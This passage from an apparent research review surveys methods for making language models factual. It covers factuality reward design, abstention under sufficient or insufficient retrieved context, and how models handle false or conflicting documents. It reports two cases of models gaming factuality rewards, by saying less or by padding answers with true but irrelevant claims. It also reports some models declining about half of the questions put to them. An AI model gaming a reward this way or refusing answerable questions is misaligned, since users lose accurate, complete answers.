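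*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which introduced the VeriScore-based method, shows that a continuous reward can work better than this suggests. Rewarding only the share of supported claims raised that share by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. With an added reward for relevance, the share still rose by 23.1 points, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe no relevance term in their VeriScore baseline, which may explain part of its poor results on AlpacaEval.

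A relevance term needs enough weight in the reward to discourage true but irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues examined a version of this method in which the factual part of the reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. Nine supported claims out of ten score 0.82, and eighteen out of twenty score 0.86, so longer answers score higher at the same accuracy. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. But the rate was 36% to 46% across all the models that wrote long answers, so the training doesn't seem to have made the problem worse.

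A model can most easily game an all-or-nothing reward by saying less. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 only if its answer had no unsupported or contradicted sentence, a stricter rule than Binary RAR's. Half the training prompts came with a document. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, while coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 0.459 to 0.334. In creative writing, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent dropped from 20.8% to 10.8%.

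Their remedy was to write a checklist of key points for each question and reward a mixture:

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P ,$$

where $G$ is 1 for a fully supported answer and 0 otherwise, $C$ is coverage of the checklist, and $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. This raised coverage to 0.499 and the creative-writing win rate to 29.2%, but only 27.3% of answers were fully supported. Rewarding coverage alone pushed that share down to 9.7%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the same trade-off with a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and precision, which stays low if either one is low.

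### Attempts to repeat the gains

The main test of Binary RAR by another group found much smaller effects. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained several models with it and tested them on five sets of questions that need long answers. Below, "precision" is the share of claims that are supported, and "recall" compares the number of supported claims with a typical number for that kind of question.

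| | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 → 54.9 | 75.0 → 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 → 62.7 | 79.4 → 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 63.8 | 79.9 → 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 → 62.6 | 67.7 → 81.0 |

Llama improved by stating more supported facts, while its precision stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B's largest long-form improvement on biographies, but Llama's precision there fell from 30.7 to 29.6.

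Luo and colleagues drew their training prompts from ELI5 instead of WildChat and used GPT-5 for scoring, and these differences from the original study could matter. They were also comparing Binary RAR with their own method, and researchers often tune a competing method less carefully. Still, a gain that disappears with a new set of prompts is less general than the original results suggest.

Amatya and colleagues didn't test Binary RAR, but their results for five related methods are a reason for caution. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five. When they used each method to train Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results the same way, none improved substantially on the untrained model. They also found little difference between training on fixed data, as DPO does, and reinforcement learning on fresh answers, whereas Chen and colleagues found a large one. Their training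 runs were shorter than the originals, in one case a tenth as long, so the methods may do better with full-length training. The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about twenty points.

In Luo and colleagues' own method, the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then writes an answer from the reliable steps. They also tested it with documents in the input, which allows a direct comparison between training a model to be selective and giving it documents to read. The scores are for Qwen3-8B and combine precision and recall. FAVA is a set of questions whose answers draw on several sources.

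| | Biographies | FAVA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From memory, no extra training | 39.9 | 71.2 |
| From memory, Binary RAR | 40.1 | 72.0 |
| From memory, reliability labels | 49.7 | 73.4 |
| With documents, no extra training | 84.4 | 73.2 |
| With documents, reliability labels | 86.5 | 76.4 |

For biographies, documents helped far more than either kind of training, probably because the model lacked most of the facts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which checks claims against web search results and so favors a model that has read similar pages. On FAVA, documents and reliability labels each added about two points, and together they added five.

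## Google's sufficient-context experiments: documents and the willingness to abstain

In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, documents helped far more than training when the model lacked the facts. But retrieval sometimes returns pages that don't contain the answer, and then the model should usually abstain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do this in *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study by Google and two American universities published at ICLR 2025. They sorted questions by whether the documents contained enough to answer them, and counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each group.

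### What makes a context sufficient

A question has sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, but not necessarily true.

Reaching the answer may take up to four steps of reasoning, but every link must be in the text. A document stating that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to answer where Bob was born. If it also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the context is sufficient. Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about his train ride from Paris to Marseille resolves the ambiguity.

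Sufficiency is stricter than relevance. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A page explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find the requested page is highly relevant, and a retriever might well rank it first, but only a page that names the laboratory, CERN, is sufficient.

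Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which is whether the text supports a particular answer. A context that supports the given answer is always sufficient, but a sufficient context may support a different answer. For example, the United States has required labels for nine food allergens since adding sesame in 2023. If a benchmark's answer key still gave eight, an up-to-date page would be sufficient but wouldn't support that answer. Because a sufficiency check needs no answer key, a deployed system can run one before it answers.

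### Labeling the questions

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each question and its documents. They prompted it to break the question into steps, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and work through them using the documents before choosing a label. On 115 cases labeled by people, Gemini matched the human labels 93% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 87% without it. Searching the documents for the text of the correct answer matched the human labels 81% of the time. Because the sample is small, the 93% figure has a margin of error of about five points either way.

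They then applied this rater to three sets of questions:

| | Questions | Source of the documents | Sufficient context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FreshQA, time-sensitive facts | 452 | Web pages chosen by people | 77% |
| MuSiQue, chains of two to four simpler questions | 500 | 20 snippets supplied with each question | 45% |
| HotpotQA, often needing two articles | 500 | Top five search results | about 44% |

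Allowing 10,000 tokens of documents instead of 6,000 barely changed these shares. More than half of the MuSiQue and HotpotQA questions came without enough evidence, so a single accuracy score on them combines answers the model found in the documents with answers it recalled or guessed. Rashtchian told VentureBeat that a company probably has a lot to gain from improving its retrieval or its documents if fewer than 80–90% of its questions come with sufficient context.

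### How models respond to each kind of context

The clearest breakdown covers the human-labeled cases, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. Each cell lists the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

| | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
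| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Four of the five models answered at least one question in eight incorrectly even when they were given the evidence. Claude gave only two wrong answers when it had the evidence, but 19 when the evidence was missing.

Joren and colleagues conclude from the three larger benchmarks that models given insufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they abstain, and they note that this tendency is strongest on questions that need several facts. On these 52 questions, however, all five models abstained more often than they answered wrongly.

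### Right answers without enough evidence

On the larger benchmarks, the big models also gave many right answers even with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues put the share at 35–62%. Their appendix gives slightly different figures, shown here as the percentage of right answers with sufficient context, then with insufficient context.

| | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
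| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

GPT-4o answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents, which could account for most of its 59.5%. But the researchers still found many correct answers after removing the questions that a model could answer without documents.

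Some of the correct answers that models give without sufficient context are lucky guesses. A guess has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and "Which band has more members?" offers only two choices. In other cases, the documents supply part of the answer and the model's parametric knowledge the rest. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The document lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model that knows the sitcom can supply.

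The rater's mistakes also affect the results, especially on FreshQA. On the human-labeled cases, it missed about 6% of sufficient contexts. Because most FreshQA contexts are sufficient, that rate would put many of them in the insufficient group. If the rater made errors at the same rates on FreshQA, about 23% of the contexts it called insufficient were actually sufficient. Gemini answers 89% of questions correctly when the context is sufficient, so these mislabeled cases would account for about half of the 41% it got right in the insufficient group. On MuSiQue, the same calculation accounts for only about 4 of the 49.5 percentage points. The estimate rests on only eight rater errors, but it suggests that the FreshQA figures overstate how well models do without sufficient context.

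### Whether documents make models abstain less

Joren and colleagues report that adding documents makes models abstain less often. With documents, Claude's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence.

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the dataset behind them, and Claude's 52% doesn't seem to fit any of the three datasets. Combined with the shares of sufficient context, the table above shows that Claude answered between about 51% and 64% of the questions correctly with documents, which leaves less than 50% for abstentions and wrong answers together.

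The wording of the prompt may also have discouraged abstaining. The prompt for answering with documents called for an accurate answer ending in "The answer is:" and did not include "I don't know" as an option. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o stopped answering questions with missing evidence when simply instructed to abstain from them, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

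The comparison is cleaner for two small open models in the same study, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, because their prompts invited "I don't know" both with and without documents. The arrows show the change when the researchers added documents.

| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, MuSiQue | 2.8% → 19.6% | 76.4% → 53.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 57.0% → 40.4% | 24.2% → 22.8% |
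| Mistral, MuSiQue | 6.6% → 28.8% | 29.8% → 11.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.2% | 60.4% → 44.2% |

Abstentions fell in three of the four cases, and wrong answers also fell in three. The documents mostly replaced abstentions and wrong answers with right ones. The exception was Llama on MuSiQue, where abstentions fell by about 23 points, of which 17 became right answers and 6 became wrong ones. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the extra errors cancelled out the extra right answers, and the score stayed at about −0.6.

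Rashtchian and Juan give a more dramatic example, in which Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The first figure covers all the questions, but the second covers only those whose documents lacked the answer, which may have been harder to begin with. To isolate the effect of insufficient documents, researchers would have to test the model on the same questions with and without them, using the same instructions.

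### Deciding when to answer

A system that abstained whenever the context failed the sufficiency check would lose many right answers. On MuSiQue, Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall from about 65 right answers per 100 questions to 37.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. For Gemini and GPT, they ask the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, which are cheaper to run many times, they sample 20 answers and repeatedly ask the model whether they are correct. A logistic regression then estimates the chance that the answer is not a hallucination:

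$$s = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 u),$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $u$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not. The system learns the weights $w$ from examples and, like GopherCite, answers only if $s$ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the weights are −2, 3 and 1 and the threshold is 0.6. An answer with confidence 0.7 scores 0.75 if the context is sufficient, so the system gives it. With insufficient context it scores 0.52, and the system abstains. At a confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.67 even with insufficient context, so the model still answers, using what it learned in training.

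To keep costs down, the researchers labeled the contexts with FLAMe, a smaller Google model that takes 1,600 tokens at a time. They split longer contexts into pieces and called a context sufficient if any one piece was. This rule probably misses cases where two pieces each hold half of the evidence, which would make the label less useful for questions that need several facts.

The reported gain over using confidence alone is 2–10% more right answers among the questions the system answers. For Gemini on HotpotQA, the gain was just over 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions. If that means percentage points, it comes to three or four more right answers per 100 questions asked. Gemma gained over 10% on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds but nothing on MuSiQue, where it got only 18.4% of questions right and the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight.

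A failed check can also trigger another search, as in the Google product that Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds nothing about allergies. The checker detects the gap and starts a new search for words such as "rashes". The system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 questions that require several facts, while choosing among four document collections.

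That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't separate the remaining 9.9% into wrong answers and abstentions. The announcement gives no results for questions that no document answers. In the doctor's case, the record may not mention an allergic reaction because there wasn't one, so the system also needs a rule for when to stop searching and report that it found nothing.

### Training a model to decline

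Running a second model before every answer takes time and money, so Joren and colleagues also tried to teach Llama and Mistral to abstain. They fine-tuned each model on three versions of a set of 2,000 questions with documents. The first version kept all the correct answers. The second replaced 400 answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know", and the third replaced 400 only where the context was insufficient. The table shows the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers on MuSiQue.

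| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 19.6 / 53.6 / 26.8 | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 |
| All correct answers | 29.2 / 31.4 / 39.4 | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 |
| "I don't know" at random | 26.8 / 37.2 / 36.0 | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 |
| "I don't know" where context was insufficient | 25.0 / 38.8 / 36.2 | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 |

Fine-tuning on answers alone made both models guess more, and Mistral stopped abstaining altogether. The "I don't know" examples restored only part of the lost abstention. In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) write that fine-tuning "does not really work".

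The experiment was not a strong test, though. In the HotpotQA data, about 1,120 of the 2,000 training questions would have had insufficient context. Only 400 of them had "I don't know" as the answer, so about 720 examples still trained the model to answer without enough evidence. The researchers also kept whichever checkpoint gave the most right answers, which favors a model that guesses.

Preference training gives a more direct signal for abstaining than fine-tuning on "I don't know", which only provides an example to imitate. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) presents Trust-Align, which uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models to cite their documents and to refuse when the documents lack the answer. When the context is insufficient, the preferred response in a pair can be a refusal and the rejected one an unsupported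 answer.

The drawback is that a model trained to refuse whenever its documents lack sufficient information would also withhold correct answers it could give from memory. In Google's benchmarks, such answers made up a third or more of the large models' responses to insufficient context. Withholding them may be acceptable for a tool that must show a source for every claim. A general assistant could answer from memory and tell the user that the documents don't confirm the answer.

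### Newer models without search

The Google experiments used models from 2024. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues asked newer models 6,000 specialist questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without giving them documents or search. Their prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

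Their "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%, or about 49% of all questions. The table converts the published figures in the same way and adds average scores for two penalties.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
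| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −0.10 | −1.09 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0.00 | −0.78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 0.05 | −0.58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −0.06 | −0.50 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score of all 36 models under the benchmark's own penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, the much less knowledgeable Haiku would have beaten Opus because it guessed less, but all four models would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

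A model that doesn't know an answer can abstain instead of guessing. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama was wrong 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions, which limits their usefulness. The paper recommends that models at least tell users where to look for the answer when they abstain.

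Guessing was still common in 2026. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centered models, compares them with others on a version of SimpleQA. Two of the three frontier models guessed on almost every question they couldn't answer correctly, while all six Jais models mostly abstained. The Jais developers ran the comparison themselves, but it suggests that a model's tendency to guess depends on how its developers train it.

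### Newer models with search off and on

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the same 15 models on one set of questions without search and another with it, giving every model the same search engine. The wrong answers below are the responses left after subtracting right answers and abstentions, so they may include a few that the grader couldn't classify.

| | No search: right | Abstained | Wrong | With search: right | Abstained | Wrong |
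| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 31.3% | 39.8% | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% |

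The two halves of the table use different questions, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of turning search on. The first set contains only questions that five open models all failed to answer from memory. Questions in the second set often require several searches, and the researchers removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. Gemini models also helped build both sets and graded the answers, which could affect comparisons between companies.

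Still, the results don't suggest that search generally makes current models abstain less. All 15 gave fewer wrong answers on the search questions, but eight abstained less often on them and seven abstained more. GPT-5 mini's abstention rate was 45 points lower with search and its rate of correct answers was 52 points higher, as one would hope if search supplies facts that a small model lacks.

The benchmark doesn't record whether each search found sufficient evidence, so a wrong answer could come from a failed search or a misread page. Applying a sufficiency check like Google's to the pages each model retrieved would distinguish these cases and show how often current models abstain when the evidence is missing.

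## False and conflicting documents: controlled tests and invented web pages

A check for sufficient context doesn't protect against false pages. Sources also often disagree with each other. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an estimate that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict one another. When a document disagrees with a model's parametric knowledge, the model can ignore a correct document or rely on a false one. Training against one of these errors often makes the other more likely.

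### How far a document should change an answer

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer is A, and the only alternative is B. It then reads a document that gives B. If such documents are right with probability $r$, whichever answer is true, Bayes' rule puts the new probability of B at

$$P(B \mid \text{document}) = \frac{0.2\,r}{0.2\,r + 0.8\,(1-r)} .$$

If such documents are right 90% of the time, the probability of B rises from 20% to 69%, and the model should switch. It rises to just 27% if they are right 60% of the time, so the model should keep A. The break-even point is $r = 0.8$, which equals the model's initial confidence in A.

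No fixed rule works in both cases. Always following the document would be right in 69% of these conflicts in the first case and 27% in the second, while always ignoring it would be right in 31% and 73%. *Don't Pick a Winner* makes the same objection to existing methods, which decide which source to favor before they see the question. It reports that tests of thirteen methods agreed with its theory.

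Further pages add evidence only if they are independent. With $r = 0.6$, each independent page that gives B multiplies the odds of B by 1.5, so four of them raise its probability to 56%. If the other three copied the first, the probability stays at 27%.

In practice a model has no reliable estimate of either number. It has the probabilities it assigns to its own words, which may be badly calibrated, and what it can infer from a page's source and style.

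### Why models learn to ignore documents

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on example answers, usually done before preference training. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that it makes a model better at using a document supplied with the question, but only at first. They tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia models with about 7 billion weights on three public sets of instructions. During tuning, they tested the models with documents that contradict well-known facts, such as a passage naming Lyon as the capital of France, and counted how often each model gave the document's answer.

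For Llama 2, this reliance on the context rose from 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to around 35%. On questions about fictional world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading-comprehension test, kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the decline. Prompting the model to prioritize the context didn't prevent the decline.

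The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the drop in reliance on the documents. Reliance still fell after they removed every training example that named a country or capital, so the cause wasn't that the models had memorized facts during tuning that contradicted the test documents. It also fell when they trained only on examples with a context, and even on a dataset where the answer always appears word for word in the passage, so a shortage of documents in the training data doesn't explain the drop either.

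They attribute this to the many training examples that include a document the model doesn't need. For example, a model needs the document to answer which instrument an unknown person called Emmy played, but it may already know that Einstein played the violin without reading a similar passage about him.

Each example's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to the gap between the right word's probability and 1. Suppose the model initially gives the right word a probability of 0.05 in the Emmy example and 0.5 in the Einstein example (these numbers are invented). The gaps are 0.95 and 0.5, so the Emmy example has the larger effect and the model learns to read the passage. Once the probabilities reach 0.95 and 0.8, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.2. The Einstein example now has the larger effect, and the model can improve on it by drawing on its memory.

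Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a one-layer model under simplifying assumptions. They also tested it on Llama 2 by removing the quarter of the training examples that the model could answer most easily without the context. Reliance on the context then barely fell, which supports the explanation. However, training on the filtered data also lowered scores on standard benchmarks, and such filtering is difficult for the many datasets that don't store the context separately from the question.

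Other remedies also had drawbacks. Adding examples with false documents, equal to 10% of the original data, made the model follow false biographies more often. But it didn't help the model follow instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, and accuracy on the reading-comprehension test fell from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that direct the model's attention helped on one of the three tests and could lower benchmark scores.

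All these tests count repeating a false document as a success. That makes sense for testing whether a model follows its context, but a model that rejects "Lyon" has given the accurate answer. The results apply to correct documents only if the model treats a genuine change, such as a new president of Peru, the same way as an invented one. It probably does when the change came after its training cutoff, because its weights contain nothing that would distinguish the two.

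### Later tests of instruction tuning

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. After instruction tuning, models became worse at extracting information from a supplied text when the input used the chat format. An earlier version, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), reports that few instructions in three common datasets depend on a supplied text. Marking those few during training improved the models' use of context.

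*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer models before and after tuning. It presented the same false fact either as one sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a short passage that also said Messi had been drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| | One sentence: before tuning | After | Passage: before tuning | After |
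| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more skeptical of a bare one-sentence assertion but hardly affected their trust in a fluent passage. The details in the passage are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same false text. Retrieved web pages look more like the passage than the single sentence, so this skepticism would do little to protect a RAG system.

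The study also located the attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another) responsible for these choices. These were mostly the same before and after tuning, which suggests that tuning changes how strongly existing parts of the model act. Because the researchers compared only the start and end points, they couldn't see whether reliance first rose.

Ignoring the context remains a problem in much larger models. *CL-bench* (2026) gives models new knowledge in the prompt and sets tasks that depend on it. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best solved only 25.3% of tasks even in the easiest of the four categories. Most failures involved ignoring or misapplying the supplied knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro ignored it in 56.3% of its failures and misapplied it in 65.9%, with some failures counted in both groups. The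 tasks are also hard for other reasons, so the benchmark doesn't show how often stored knowledge caused a failure.

### ClashEval's altered documents

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the opposite error in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions about drug dosages, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each paired with a document that contained the answer. They changed the answer in the document by increasing amounts. Numbers for dosages, records and news ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The name Bob Green, for example, became "Rob Greene", then the fictitious "Bilgorn Grevalle" and the absurd "Blob Lawnface".

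Each model answered each question first without a document and then with one. The first column below covers questions the model got right before it saw a wrong document. The second covers questions it got wrong before it saw a correct one.

| | Gave up its right answer for the document's wrong one | Gave the document's right answer in place of its wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
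| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted corrections from documents about equally often, but GPT-4o repeated errors from documents almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. So a model can become better at rejecting false documents without becoming much worse at using true ones.

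Models followed the document less often as its value moved further from the truth, so they were most likely to accept small, plausible errors. In one question, for example, the original document correctly gave the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the altered document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted 45 mg.

Confidence also mattered, though less than in the Bayes example. Depending on the subject, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability the model assigned to its own answer lowered its chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points. At that rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the chance by only 10 to 45 points.

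Wu and colleagues then tried using this confidence directly. They compared the probability of the model's answer without the document to that of its answer with it, converted both to percentile ranks, and kept the higher one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Its rate of wrongly following the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while its rate of wrongly ignoring the document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. (These rates are half as large as those measured within each group of questions, apparently because the paper counts each error over both groups together.)

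Adding four more documents on similar subjects had a comparable effect. The share of cases in which GPT-4o followed the wrong document fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, but its use of the correct one also fell slightly, from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus followed wrong documents 5 percentage points less often, but correct ones 12 points less often.

The benchmark contains far more errors than a normal collection of documents, as its creators acknowledge, so these percentages don't predict how often a deployed system will repeat a falsehood. A model that treats most documents as correct will do badly on this benchmark but may do well on an ordinary collection.

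Models newer than those of 2024 still have this weakness. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave five models a single document that contradicted what they had learned in training. Four followed the document in 94% to 99% of cases, even when they were most confident in their own answer. The paper also cites earlier research in which an irrelevant passage displaced a learned answer more than 60% of the time.

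Models that can search for other sources don't reliably use them to catch false claims. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), agents searched an artificial internet in which typically one article made a false claim and several independent ones contradicted it. The paper attributes the agents' failures to poor searching and comparison of evidence, since the correct information was available.

### Rewarding trust in the document

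Developers can use preference training to make a model follow its documents. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train open models on preference pairs built from false documents about well-known people and places. In one document, the footballer Bobby Moore is a US citizen and Željko Komšić is the American president. The question is who is head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. The preferred response answers Komšić, with reasoning based on the document. The rejected response, which the researchers call "stubborn", answers Charles III, with reasoning based on the real facts.

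The table gives results on questions that need only one fact.

| | Gave the document's false answer: before → after | Gave the true answer: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 25.6% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 44.3% → 12.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 40.5% → 11.0% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 43.3% → 11.6% |

Training on comparisons between responses was essential. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2 on the preferred responses alone, it followed the document 24.8% of the time, hardly more than before.

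When the document is false, this training makes answers better supported by the document but less accurate. Every pair rewards the answer that follows the document, so the training includes no examples of rejecting one. In the Bayes example's terms, the model learns to act as if $r$ were close to 1, however unreliable the documents are.

That may be acceptable for a tool that reports what a contract or company manual contains, because the document defines the right answer. It is riskier on the open web. Bi and colleagues found no loss on TruthfulQA after the training, but that benchmark's questions come without false documents, so the result doesn't address this risk.

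GPT-4o followed the false document on only 12.1% of Bi and colleagues' single-fact questions, compared with 60.8% in ClashEval. The difference probably comes from the questions. Bi and colleagues chose subjects from the most visited Wikipedia pages, whose facts models recall very well, while ClashEval includes dosages and obscure names. They also didn't count a response as following the document if it mentioned the true answer. How often a model follows a false document therefore depends heavily on which facts a test uses.

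Another approach is to mix correct and false documents in training and reward accuracy. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to encourage the model to fall back on parametric knowledge when a document looks unreliable. The paper compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning using GRPO, the group-based method used for Binary RAR, on the multi-step questions from Context-DPO's benchmark.

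| Qwen2.5, 7B | Right answers with a correct document | Right answers with a false document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| GRPO, 1% false documents in training | 73.6% | 14.3% |
| Knowledgeable-R1, 1% false | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| GRPO, 50% false | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1, 50% false | 75.1% | 43.9% |

With half the training documents false, Knowledgeable-R1 scores 2.5 points lower on correct documents and 17 points higher on false ones. If these rates held in use, it would be the better choice whenever more than about 13% of documents were false. The paper argues that the method learns to recognize unreliable text instead of absorbing the error rate of its training data. The improvement with only 1% false documents partly supports this, but the model resisted falsehoods far better after training on many of them, so the mix clearly matters. A score of 43.9%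 is still low for questions about well-known subjects.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with supporting text ground their answers better but store and use less parametric knowledge. A model needs that knowledge to recognize a false document.

Researchers call the goal of trusting context only when it deserves trust "situated faithfulness", according to *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026). The paper also shows how answer format can complicate measuring progress toward this goal. Its prompts for following the context and for using memory produced differently formatted answers, and an automatic scorer that handles one format better can make this look like a difference in accuracy.

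### Invented pages that chatbots repeated

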